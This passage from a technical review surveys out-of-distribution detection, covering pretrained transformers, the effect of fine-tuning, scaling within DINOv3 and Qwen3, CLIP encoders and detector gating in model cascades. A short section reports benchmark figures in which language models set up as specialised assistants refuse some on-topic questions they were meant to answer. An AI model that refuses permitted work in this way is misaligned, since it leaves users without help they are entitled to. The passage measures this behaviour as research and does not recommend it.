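The amount of pretraining data doesn't explain the gain either. GloVe vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens, roughly 280 times as many as BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the diversity of the data and the self-supervised task, in which the training targets come from the text itself, each explain part of the effect.

The GloVe figure also shows that the older models used some pretraining, since their word vectors were pretrained and only the network that combined them into a judgment about a sentence started from scratch. BERT and RoBERTa also differ from these models in size and architecture. They are transformers, which relate every word in a text to every other. The experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues shows that pretrained transformers detect novel text much better than the models they replaced. It does not show how much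 of the difference is due to pretraining, because it did not include a transformer trained on SST-2 alone.

The same study tested OOD generalization. An LSTM trained to judge the similarity of image captions scored 75.7 on image captions (a correlation with human ratings, times 100) but only 38.3 on video captions. RoBERTa scored 94.2 on image captions and 94.3 on video captions. The AUROCs do not generally suggest that generalizing this well harms detection, though RoBERTa's false alarms on captions would be consistent with such harm.

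### Near-OOD images and the vision transformer

Most of these tests used novel inputs that were fairly different from the familiar data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tested a harder case, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. The two datasets share no classes, but many of their classes are similar, such as buses and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 and automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10. The best previous AUROC for this pair was about 85%.

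The researchers took a vision transformer pretrained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned all of its weights on CIFAR-100. A vision transformer treats patches of an image much as BERT treats words. Detection with the Mahalanobis score reached 95.5% for this model and 96.2% for a hybrid that adds a ResNet at the input. MSP reached about 92% for both. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they scored about 96%.

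Pretraining alone can't explain this jump, because other networks with the same pretraining data did not all make it:

| Network, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT) | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide (BiT) | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |

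The pretrained ResNet-50 scores below the earlier record. The larger ResNet is slightly more accurate than the vision transformer but detects out-of-distribution inputs less well. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention mechanism, nearly matches the transformer, so attention isn't essential. Fort and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps some architectures more than others. But they report no vision transformer trained from scratch, so readers can't tell from the table how much the transformer gained from pretraining.

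Pretraining with labels seems to add about four points to the Mahalanobis AUROC. A vision transformer pretrained without labels, by a method called DINO, reached 88.8% after fine-tuning. A transformer of the same size pretrained with labels reached 93.1%, even when its fine-tuning was stopped early to roughly match the DINO model's accuracy (near 89%). However, ImageNet-21k also contains many of the subjects in CIFAR-10, so the test images may not have been entirely novel.

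In another experiment from the same paper, detection depended heavily on how images were scored. CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs, can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. When CLIP was given only the CIFAR-100 names and images were scored by its confidence over them, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images was 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names, and scoring images by the total probability assigned to the CIFAR-100 names, raised the AUROC to 94.7%. CLIP's features evidently distinguish the two sets much better than its confidence over the CIFAR-100 names does. The second score requires knowing the names of the novel classes in advance.

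Fort and colleagues also tested DNA sequences. Each classifier learned ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and was tested on how well it detected sequences from classes discovered after 2016. With the Mahalanobis distance, a convolutional network reached an AUROC of 64.8%, and a BERT-style model pretrained to fill in missing letters of DNA reached 77.5%. The two models again differed in architecture as well as pretraining. The pretraining data also included unlabelled sequences from classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, so the BERT-style model was exposed to bacteria outside the ten known classes, though not to the post-2016 classes in the test.

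### Does fine-tuning help or erase the signal?

In the CIFAR experiment, fine-tuning was essential. Before fine-tuning, the vision transformer's features separated the familiar classes from one another, but the Mahalanobis score didn't separate them well from novel ones. When the detector also received a few labelled novel images, the fine-tuned model reached 98.7% with one example of each novel class, while the model without fine-tuning needed ten to reach 95.7%.

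*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) found nearly the opposite in text. It compared the frozen features of a pretrained RoBERTa-base model with the same model's features after ten epochs of fine-tuning. The familiar data were forum posts from 20 Newsgroups, and the novel data came from seven other datasets. With the Mahalanobis score, the frozen features gave an FPR95 of 0% on six of the seven and 1.2% on the other. After ordinary fine-tuning, FPR95 ranged from 8.7% to 28.5%. Two other fine-tuning methods did not match the frozen features either.

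But all of these novel texts came from a different domain, meaning a different source and style of writing. When Uppaal and colleagues split one collection of news articles by topic, so that familiar and novel texts differed only in their classes, the result reversed. The frozen features had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 55%, barely above chance, and fine-tuning raised it to 87.7%. With a score based on the distance to the nearest familiar example, the frozen features reached 81.6% and fine-tuning raised this to 92.5%.

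Their explanation is that frozen RoBERTa places all texts from one domain in a single tight cluster, separate from the clusters of other domains. A text from a new domain is therefore far from the familiar cluster, but an article on a new topic in the same domain lies inside it. Fine-tuning splits the familiar cluster into one cluster per class. Articles on new topics then fall between these clusters, where they are easier to detect. Texts from new domains also end up between the clusters, closer to familiar texts than before.

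Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, found the same split in images. They used eight collections that each have a uniform look, such as satellite photographs or slides of colon tissue, and DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. All the figures below use the Mahalanobis score:

| Model and novel inputs | Measure | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
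| RoBERTa: short film reviews, after long ones | FPR95 | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| RoBERTa: new topics in the same news source | FPR95 | 93.9% | 46.7% |
| DINOv2: images from other domains | FAR95 | 1.1% | 22.3% |
| DINOv2: new classes in the same domain | FAR95 | 81.2% | 68.3% |

This resolves the apparent conflict with the CIFAR result. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain small photographs of everyday objects, so telling them apart mostly means detecting new classes, where fine-tuning helps. The same explanation fits a finding in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Frozen DINOv2 was a strong detector with ImageNet as the familiar data, and fine-tuning it on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four novel sets, which consisted largely of scenes, textures and wild species.

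Yang and colleagues use a small linear model to show why fine-tuning discards information about the domain. Suppose an input is $x = y\,a + s$, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, $a$ is the direction that carries the label, and $s$ is everything else. The model computes features $z = Ax$ and classifies them with weights $w$, at a training loss of

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top A x})\bigr] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\bigl(\|w\|^2 + \|A\|^2\bigr)$$

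The second term penalizes large weights. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions other than $a$ adds to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best solution sets it to zero. If a novel input differs from a familiar one by some $\delta$ at right angles to $a$, then $A\delta = 0$ and the two inputs have the same features. In the two-feature example, this penalty would gradually remove the student's leftover weight on $x_2$.

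Real networks come close to this. On the colon slides, with six known classes, the features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 varied along only about five effective directions out of 2,048. To counter this, Yang and colleagues added a loss that makes the network predict the part of frozen DINOv2's features that doesn't distinguish the known classes. This raised the number of effective directions on the colon slides to about twelve. Averaged over the eight collections, the ResNet's FAR95 with the Mahalanobis score fell from 25.6% to 13.9% for other domains and from 70.1% to 59.1% for new classes. Detection improved when the lost features were restored, which is good evidence that losing them was a cause of the poor detection.

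### Choosing a detector for a cascade

Fine-tuning can gradually harm detection, depending on the score used. When Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on forum posts and used RTE as the out-of-distribution data, classification accuracy rose from 79.1% after one epoch to 85.8% after ten. Over the same period, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 96.1% to 94.5%, while that of MSP rose from 75.7% to 83.3%. Monitoring only MSP would suggest that fine-tuning was improving detection, even though the features were losing information about the domain. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early as a compromise between accuracy and detection.

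Training only a final layer on top of the frozen features would preserve the signal, but in their tests such a classifier reached 61% accuracy, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. A cascade could instead use a frozen copy of the small model to detect out-of-distribution inputs and a fine-tuned copy to answer. This roughly doubles the computation in the small-model stage, and the frozen copy would still miss most new classes within a familiar domain. The message about a smoking charger belongs to such a class, since it comes from the same customers and is written in the same style as the messages about billing.

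A near-perfect domain detector can also cause far too many deferrals. When long IMDb film reviews were the familiar data, frozen RoBERTa flagged 99.6% of the short SST-2 reviews as novel. But BERT Base classified 87.6% of SST-2 reviews correctly after Hendrycks and colleagues trained it on IMDb, so most of those deferrals would have been unnecessary.

Results with newer pretrained models weaken the case for fine-tuning, though it may still help. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports 94.3% on the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 test using frozen features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. This is close to the fine-tuned vision transformer's 2021 result. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study of the LLaMA language models in which detection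 worked without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on familiar data could still improve it.

For customer messages, the closest comparison is *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026). It tests a fine-tuned RoBERTa against Claude Haiku, a much larger language model that received only a description of the categories, on a dataset of requests with 150 known purposes. The two were statistically tied on overall performance, and RoBERTa was about a thousand times cheaper and faster. But Claude Haiku recognized 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, those that fitted none of the 150 purposes, while RoBERTa recognized only 58.1%. The models differ in size, pretraining and method of use, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. Recall alone also doesn't show how many in-scope requests each model wrongly rejected. If a cascade ran this RoBERTa first and passed on only the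 requests it flagged as out of scope, about two in five out-of-scope requests would never reach Claude Haiku, which recognizes most such requests.

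## Experiments that vary size within one model family

Models from one family usually share an architecture, pretraining data and a training recipe, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of size. BERT Base and BERT Large, one such pair, had nearly the same mean AUROC. Barkley and colleagues tested three sizes each of DINOv3, Meta's family of vision transformers, and Qwen3, Alibaba's family of language models. They kept every network frozen and fitted their detectors to in-distribution inputs without labels.

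### Two detectors that need no labels

One detector is a simplified Mahalanobis score. It has no labels, so it can't compute a mean for each class and instead fits one mean and one covariance matrix to all the familiar data. It adds 0.0001 to each diagonal entry of the matrix to guarantee that the matrix has an inverse. The novelty of a new input is the Mahalanobis distance of its feature vector $z$ from the mean. For an image, $z$ is the vector that summarizes the whole image. For a text, it is the average of the network's internal vectors for all the tokens.

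The other detector, ReSCOPED, checks whether the density of familiar data around an input has a typical shape. A small diffusion model with about 8 million parameters first learns to remove noise from familiar feature vectors. To do this, it has to estimate $s(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z)$, which gives the direction in which familiar data become denser and how steeply. ReSCOPED then divides the squared length of this slope by the local curvature:

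$$T(z) = \frac{\|s(z)\|^2}{\kappa(z)}, \qquad \kappa(z) = -\text{Tr}\bigl(\nabla_z s(z)\bigr)$$

Finally, it compares $T(z)$ with the values for familiar inputs. A value that is rare among them marks the input as novel.

ReSCOPED and the Mahalanobis score can disagree. Suppose familiar features follow a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions. The density is highest at the origin, but almost every sample lies about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ away from it. Here $s(z) = -z$ and $\kappa(z) = 1000$, so $T(z) = \|z\|^2/1000$. This value is near 1 for a typical sample, 3.6 for a point at distance 60, and 0 at the origin. ReSCOPED would flag both the distant point and the origin, while the Mahalanobis score would rate the origin as the most familiar point.

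### Detection by size

The hardest image test uses 200 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-200) as the familiar data. Its novel images come from SSB-hard, which contains closely related classes from ImageNet-21k, and NINCO, whose 64 classes do not overlap with ImageNet's. For text, CLINC150 contains user requests with 150 known purposes and requests that fit none of them. The SST test treats film reviews as familiar and texts from other sources as novel.

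The DINOv3 models S, B and L have 21 million, 86 million and about 300 million parameters. The Qwen3 models have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. All figures are AUROCs:

| Test | Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3: ImageNet-200, mean of both novel sets | Mahalanobis | 0.707 | 0.797 | 0.887 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.614 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| DINOv3: CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
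| | ReSCOPED | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.969 |
| DINOv3: CIFAR-10 against house numbers | Mahalanobis | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| Qwen3: CLINC150 | Mahalanobis | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.856 | 0.861 | 0.900 |
| Qwen3: SST | Mahalanobis | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.951 |
| | ReSCOPED | 0.764 | 0.876 | 0.949 |

Larger models detect near-OOD images much better. In DINOv3, each step up in size roughly quadruples the parameters and raises the Mahalanobis AUROC on ImageNet-200 by 0.09. These gains show no sign of diminishing between 21 and 300 million parameters, although theory suggested that they should as models grow.

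The gain on CLINC150 is smaller, and most of it comes between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The area under the precision-recall curve for out-of-scope requests, which is more sensitive to false alarms when novel inputs are rare, was 0.617 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.614 at 1.7 billion and 0.683 at 4 billion. The result for each size comes from a single trained model, so differences of about 0.01 could be due to chance in training.

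When house numbers are the novel data, all three sizes of DINOv3 detect them very well, but the largest does worst. The chance of wrongly ranking a random pair of one familiar and one novel image rises from 0.3% to 1.7%. This may be because familiar images also spread out more in a larger network's feature space. Barkley and colleagues saw this with familiar CIFAR-10 images, although the novel CIFAR-100 images moved outward enough to more than compensate.

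On SST, frozen BERT Base reached an AUROC of 0.965 with the Mahalanobis score, better than every Qwen3 model, although it has only about 110 million parameters. The novel texts in this test come from other domains, so even a small frozen model can detect them easily. On CLINC150, where out-of-scope requests look much like the familiar ones, BERT's AUROC was only 0.791, and all three Qwen3 models beat it. Greater size seems to help mainly when novel inputs resemble familiar ones.

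The training recipe can matter more than size. Barkley and colleagues also compared three generations of DINO at the same size, ViT-B. The Mahalanobis AUROC, averaged over nine easier image tests, was 0.961 for the first generation, 0.975 for DINOv2 and 0.990 for DINOv3. The small DINOv3 scored 0.984, higher than the DINOv2 ViT-B, which has four times as many parameters.

### Why the choice of detector matters less

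On ImageNet-200, the gap between the two detectors shrinks from 0.093 with the small DINOv3 to 0.037 with the medium and 0.005 with the large. On SST, it shrinks from 0.175 to 0.058 and then 0.002 as Qwen3 grows. On CLINC150 and on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the detectors are already nearly tied at the smallest size.

Barkley and colleagues attribute this to the features. In a small network, a novel input may differ from familiar ones only by a slight change in local density or a slight shift from the mean, and one detector may catch it while the other misses it. Larger DINOv3 models place novel images farther from the mean, which raises the images' Mahalanobis scores. The ReSCOPED scores of novel and familiar images also overlap less. These clearer differences let a simple detector find novel images as easily as a complex one.

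This explanation is plausible, but it covers only two detectors, both of which use the features directly. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared more scores on LLaMA2-7B, which is larger than any of the three Qwen3 models, and its results show that the choice of detector still matters at that size. With film reviews as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.999 for Mahalanobis, 0.636 for MSP and 0.560 for energy. When the test included banking requests from CLINC150, Mahalanobis was lowest at 0.799, compared with 0.890 for MSP and 0.887 for energy.

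The gap between detection methods can even grow with size in the related task of spotting a model's wrong answers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions. The best detector, adapted from OOD detection, improved from an AUROC of 0.589 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.669 at 8 billion. Perplexity, computed from the probabilities of the generated tokens, improved only from 0.546 to 0.587. A maximum-probability score fell from 0.567 for the smallest model to exactly 0.500 for the three larger ones, perhaps because those models gave nearly every answer a probability close to 1.

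### The smaller models are distilled students

All the DINOv3 and Qwen3 models in this comparison are themselves distilled students, but distillation played a different part in each family.

Meta trained only the 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model without a larger teacher. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that this model was then frozen and distilled into S, B, L and several other sizes. The students learned to match the teacher's outputs for whole images and for patches, without class labels. These outputs cover hundreds of thousands of learned prototypes, so they contain much more information than probabilities for ten classes. Training a student to match them is therefore more likely to preserve features that it could lose if trained on a narrow classification task.

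The Qwen3 models went through ordinary pretraining on about 36 trillion tokens. The Qwen Team then used distillation to train every model up to 14 billion parameters, as well as a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The team first trained these students on responses from larger models. It then had them write their own responses and trained them to match the logits of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. Barkley and colleagues used the finished models, not the "Base" versions that come straight from pretraining.

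The DINOv3 results therefore show how detection varies with a student's size when the teacher, data and training method stay the same. A distilled student can evidently still detect near-OOD images well, but a small one does much worse than a larger one. A cascade that ran the small DINOv3 before the large one would have this weakness. The results don't show how much any student lost relative to its teacher, because Barkley and colleagues did not test the teacher, which has 6.7 billion parameters. They also had no control models trained without distillation. The Qwen3 results are less informative about distillation, since pretraining probably produced most of the features.

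Without distillation, small models might do even worse. *DINOv2* (2023) compared two ViT-L models, one trained from scratch and one distilled from a larger model. The distilled model did better on all 12 benchmarks and sometimes outperformed the larger model. These benchmarks covered ordinary vision tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about novelty detection.

The DINOv3 pretraining data also included ImageNet-22k, which probably contains many of the SSB-hard classes. Larger students may retain more of what the teacher learned about those classes, which could explain part of their advantage on SSB-hard.

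### CLIP and other image encoders

Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared 25 pretrained image encoders. In one experiment, they trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of four CLIP models, with ImageNet as the familiar data, and measured detection with the energy score:

| CLIP model | Parameters | Pretraining pairs | AUROC on NINCO | FPR95 on NINCO |
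|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | 400 million | 0.792 | 78.3% |
| ViT-L | 303 million | 400 million | 0.863 | 67.1% |
| ViT-H | 631 million | 2 billion | 0.898 | 55.4% |
| ViT-G | 1,843 million | 2 billion | 0.904 | 49.4% |

The pretraining data changes between ViT-L and ViT-H, so only the other two steps isolate size. The step from ViT-B to ViT-L adds 0.071 to the AUROC, and the step from ViT-H to ViT-G adds 0.006. This looks like a diminishing return, which DINOv3 didn't show, but the pattern depends on the method. When Adaloglou and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels that CLIP assigned from the class names, the step from ViT-H to ViT-G added 0.038.

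ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, did better than any of these, reaching 0.954 on NINCO in the same kind of test. It has 88 million parameters, and ViT-G has about 21 times as many. ImageNet-21k's labels may suit this test unusually well, or its classes may overlap with NINCO's, but either way the choice of pretraining data mattered more than size.

Among the CLIP models, accuracy on familiar images closely predicted detection performance, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.92 on each of four benchmarks. Krumpl and colleagues found accuracy to be an unreliable guide to detection, but they varied the training recipe and kept the architecture fixed, while the CLIP models share a pretraining method and differ mainly in size and data. Scaling up can improve both accuracy and detection, even if other ways of raising accuracy don't improve detection.

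Larger size also did not protect models against images altered to fool them. Adaloglou and colleagues changed the pixels of novel images until their features resembled those of a familiar image. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, this reduced ViT-G's AUROC from 0.876 to 0.503, which is close to chance.

### Refusals by larger language models

A language model can also respond to an unfamiliar request by refusing to answer it. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave models instructions that turned them into 21 specialized assistants, such as one for a bank. They then asked each assistant questions within its area and general-knowledge questions outside it. The results below are for Qwen3 in English. "Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers:

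| Qwen3 parameters | On-topic questions refused | Off-topic questions refused | Off-topic questions refused with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 26.2% | 36.7% | 9.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 18.4% | 18.5% | 3.0% |
| 4 billion | 1.5% | 59.6% | 92.1% |
| 8 billion | 12.5% | 99.0% | 47.7% |
| 14 billion | 4.1% | 98.6% | 60.5% |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | 15.4% | 81.9% | 99.5% |
| 32 billion | 3.7% | 96.5% | 37.9% |
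| 235 billion | 1.0% | 99.3% | not tested |

With thinking turned off, the 1.7-billion-parameter model refuses on-topic and off-topic questions equally often, so its refusals don't help identify unfamiliar inputs. The 8-billion-parameter model refuses nearly all off-topic questions, which leaves larger models little room to improve. This pattern changes when thinking is turned on, and the 4-billion-parameter model refuses far more off-topic questions than the 32-billion-parameter one.

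In each of the five other families that Lei and colleagues tested, the larger of two models refused more off-topic questions. The larger Gemma model refused 94.2% of them, compared with 39.4% for the smaller one. Part of this increase came from refusing more questions in general, since refusals of on-topic questions also rose, from 6.7% to 26.3%.

A model's features may contain information about novelty that its answers don't reflect. The frozen features of Qwen3-1.7B gave an AUROC of 0.867 on CLINC150, even though the model's refusals were uninformative in the off-topic test. The two tests use different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Li, Wang and colleagues split 77 types of banking request into familiar and novel ones and tested seven frozen models, including Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. All seven separated familiar from novel requests much less well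 than they separated texts from different domains, because the banking requests are closely related.

Studies of unanswerable questions give mixed results on size. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that size had only a limited effect across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) found no steady improvement with size. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain more. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models that answer questions about their surroundings. Larger models did better within the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL families, but size didn't explain differences between architectures.

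These studies are weaker evidence about novelty detection, because an unanswerable question can closely resemble a familiar one but lack a necessary fact. Whether a model abstains also depends heavily on its training. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), Qwen3 models initially answered more than half of unanswerable questions. Ten training updates on one unanswerable arithmetic problem raised overall accuracy to 86.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 87.4% for the 8-billion one. The 1.7-billion one peaked at 80.4% after four updates, then fell to 73.1% as it began abstaining too often. In this experiment, greater size made training more stable, but most of the improvement came from the training.

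### A gate before text generation

Barkley and colleagues suggest using a detector on the model's features to screen prompts before the model replies, so that a system doesn't have to rely on the model's own refusals. A language model processes the whole prompt in a forward pass called prefill before it generates a reply token by token, and this pass already computes the features the detector needs. With Qwen3-4B, ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds on an NVIDIA 4090 graphics card. The system can then generate a reply, refuse or send the prompt to another model.

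The 5.4 milliseconds don't include the forward pass through Qwen3-4B. If Qwen3-4B is the small model in a cascade, it has to process the prompt anyway, so the gate adds little computation. But a deferred prompt needs a second prefill, because the larger model can't reuse the smaller one's internal representations. If the small model is instead a classifier the size of BERT, running Qwen3-4B for its features would take far more compute than the classifier itself. Qwen3-0.6B would take less compute, but its AUROC on CLINC150 is 0.856, compared with 0.903 for Qwen3-4B.

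A gate also needs a threshold. Barkley and colleagues set theirs at the 99th percentile of familiar scores and illustrate it with one familiar request and one out-of-scope request. Li, Wang and colleagues set the threshold from $M$ familiar examples so that the chance of rejecting a new familiar input is at most $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$, provided the input comes from the same distribution as the examples. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and 1,000 examples, the limit is about 5.1%.

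This guarantee covers false alarms but not missed novel inputs. One of their tests treated forum posts as familiar and sentence pairs from a logical-inference dataset as novel. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.84, but at the chosen threshold it flagged essentially none of the novel texts. A cascade with this gate would have answered nearly all of them with the small model.

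## Surveys of many models

Public repositories hold hundreds of image classifiers, so researchers can test far more models than they could train themselves. Surveys of these models mostly test whether classifiers that are more accurate on familiar images are also better at detecting novel ones. If so, an engineer who chose the small model in a cascade for its accuracy would also get better novelty detection.

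### The case for accuracy

Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes while flagging inputs from unknown ones. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers that were more accurate on the known classes were also better at flagging inputs from unknown ones. One might have expected the reverse, because a stronger classifier's features could fit the known classes too closely.

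The first experiment split the classes of several small datasets into known and novel, such as six CIFAR-10 classes against the other four, and used three methods to train a small convolutional network. Accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the novel ones. However, each data point was one method on one dataset, so part of the correlation reflects how hard the datasets are. With handwritten digits, known classes are easy to classify and novel ones are easy to detect, while both tasks are hard with Tiny ImageNet.

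Their ImageNet test avoids this problem because every network had the same known classes. The novel images came from two sets of 1,000 other ImageNet-21k classes, one closely related to the known classes (now called SSB-hard) and one more distant. Across several families of networks, the correlation between accuracy and novelty detection was 0.88 for the related classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00, respectively. But ResNets differ mainly in size, so the ResNet correlations are equally good evidence that larger networks detect novelty better.

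In an experiment, Vaze and colleagues also trained the small network for longer, with stronger distortions of the training images and with label smoothing, which lowers the label for the right class from 100% to, for example, 90%. Its MSP AUROC on Tiny ImageNet reached 82.7%, compared with a previously published 57.7%. Better training can therefore improve both accuracy and detection, at least in a small network that started out weak.

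The theoretical argument relies on calibration. With unlimited data, a network that minimizes the usual training loss is perfectly calibrated. If lower test error means a network is closer to this ideal, more accurate networks should be better calibrated. Their low confidence should then be a better sign that an input is novel. This last step is weak because calibration concerns only familiar inputs.

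### 525 ImageNet classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers, mainly with MSP. For each classifier, they ranked the novel classes by its average confidence on them. They then picked eleven groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest for it to detect (level 0) to the hardest (level 10), and tested it on other images of the same classes. At level 10, every classifier was near chance. One of the hardest classes was the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost exactly like the monarch, a known class. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

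Accuracy and average AUROC had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.65, on a scale where 1 means two orderings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the level. Some of this drop is expected, since correlations tend to weaken when the models differ less in accuracy.

Each classifier had its own test, but Galil and colleagues show that the scores are still comparable at level 10. Suppose classifier A does better on its own hardest classes than B does on B's. A does at least as well on B's hardest classes as on its own, because no group is harder for A than its own hardest one. A therefore also does better than B on B's hardest classes. A similar argument covers level 0, but the scores at the levels in between are not guaranteed to be comparable. Accuracy predicted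 the scores well at level 0 but poorly at level 10.

Among the most accurate fifth of models, how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones was a better predictor, with rank correlations from 0.54 to 0.77. This fits with MSP measuring uncertainty about the label.

### Size, pretraining and distillation

Across all 525 classifiers, the number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.45 with AUROC at the middle level. Within families, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.94 for ResNet, EfficientNetV2, the original vision transformer (ViT) and its variant Swin, but between −0.85 and −1.0 for Res2Net, Twins and NesT. Most families are too small to support firm conclusions. With three models, for instance, a perfectly reversed order occurs by chance one time in six. Still, the larger model isn't always the better detector, even within a family.

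Galil and colleagues then compared pairs of models that had the same architecture and training except for one change. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped most at the easiest levels, up to level 3, and distillation helped most at nearly all the harder ones. The pretraining result is hard to interpret because the novel test classes also came from ImageNet-21k.

The distillation result is more useful because each pair compares a distilled student with one trained on labels alone, which separates the effect of imitation from that of size. On average, imitating a teacher improved detection by MSP. The comparison doesn't include the teachers, so it doesn't show how much worse a student is than its larger teacher.

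The choice of score also mattered. Using the largest logit instead of MSP raised the AUROC of the best model, a large ViT, by 10.6%, but made most other models worse. The best CLIP model, given only the names of the ImageNet classes, beat 96% of the other models when the score was the image's similarity to the closest name, but its detection was mediocre when Galil and colleagues passed the similarities through a softmax.

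### One architecture, 56 ways to train it

The 56 ResNet-50 models that Krumpl and colleagues compared fall into six groups:

- one with the original training recipe
- 15 with adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to fool it
- 22 with various distortions or mixtures of the training images
- seven with contrastive or self-supervised training
- ten with newer recipes designed for high accuracy
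- one with random filters that stay fixed during training

Each model was scored with 21 detectors on eight sets of novel images. SSB-hard and NINCO were the near-OOD sets, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O were the far-OOD sets. The other three were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and synthetic images that imitate problems such as a broken camera sensor.

Detection first rises with accuracy and then falls. Up to the original recipe's accuracy of 76.19%, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38. Above that it is −0.082, and over the whole range it is 0.04. The models below illustrate the pattern, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and test sets:

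| Training | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial training at strength zero (ordinary training) | 75.90% | 88.9% |
| AugMix (blends distorted copies of one image) | 77.63% | 89.7% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.7% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.7% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.3% |

The last three are recipes from two widely used software libraries. A1 and A1h have nearly the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by nine points. AugMix improves both accuracy and detection, so a gain in accuracy doesn't have to harm detection.

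The correlation of −0.082 understates the fall in AUROC. Krumpl and colleagues report even the correlation of 0.04 as highly significant, which would be impossible with only 56 data points, so their correlations seem to pool the results of individual detectors and test sets. Accuracy can't explain the large differences between detectors or between test sets, so pooling pushes the correlation toward zero. Averaging each model's AUROC first gives a rank correlation of about −0.5 among the 26 models above 76.19% accuracy.

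Outdated detector settings are also unlikely to explain the fall, because Krumpl and colleagues retuned the adjustable detectors for each model, using a validation set that contained novel images. An engineer who doesn't know what novel inputs to expect can't tune detectors as well.

### Why accuracy helps some detectors

A familiar image that a classifier gets wrong often has low confidence, so MSP tends to mistake it for a novel one. Fewer mistakes mean fewer such false alarms. If $a$ is the accuracy on familiar images, the AUROC is a weighted average:

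$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot A_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \cdot A_{\text{wrong}}$$

$A_{\text{right}}$ is the AUROC when the familiar images are limited to those classified correctly, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the AUROC when they are limited to those misclassified. For MSP, Krumpl and colleagues found averages of 90.7% and 67.7%, respectively. If both stayed constant, raising accuracy from 55% to 76% would add almost five points to the overall AUROC, while raising it from 76.19% to TorchVision 2's 80.92% would add only about one.

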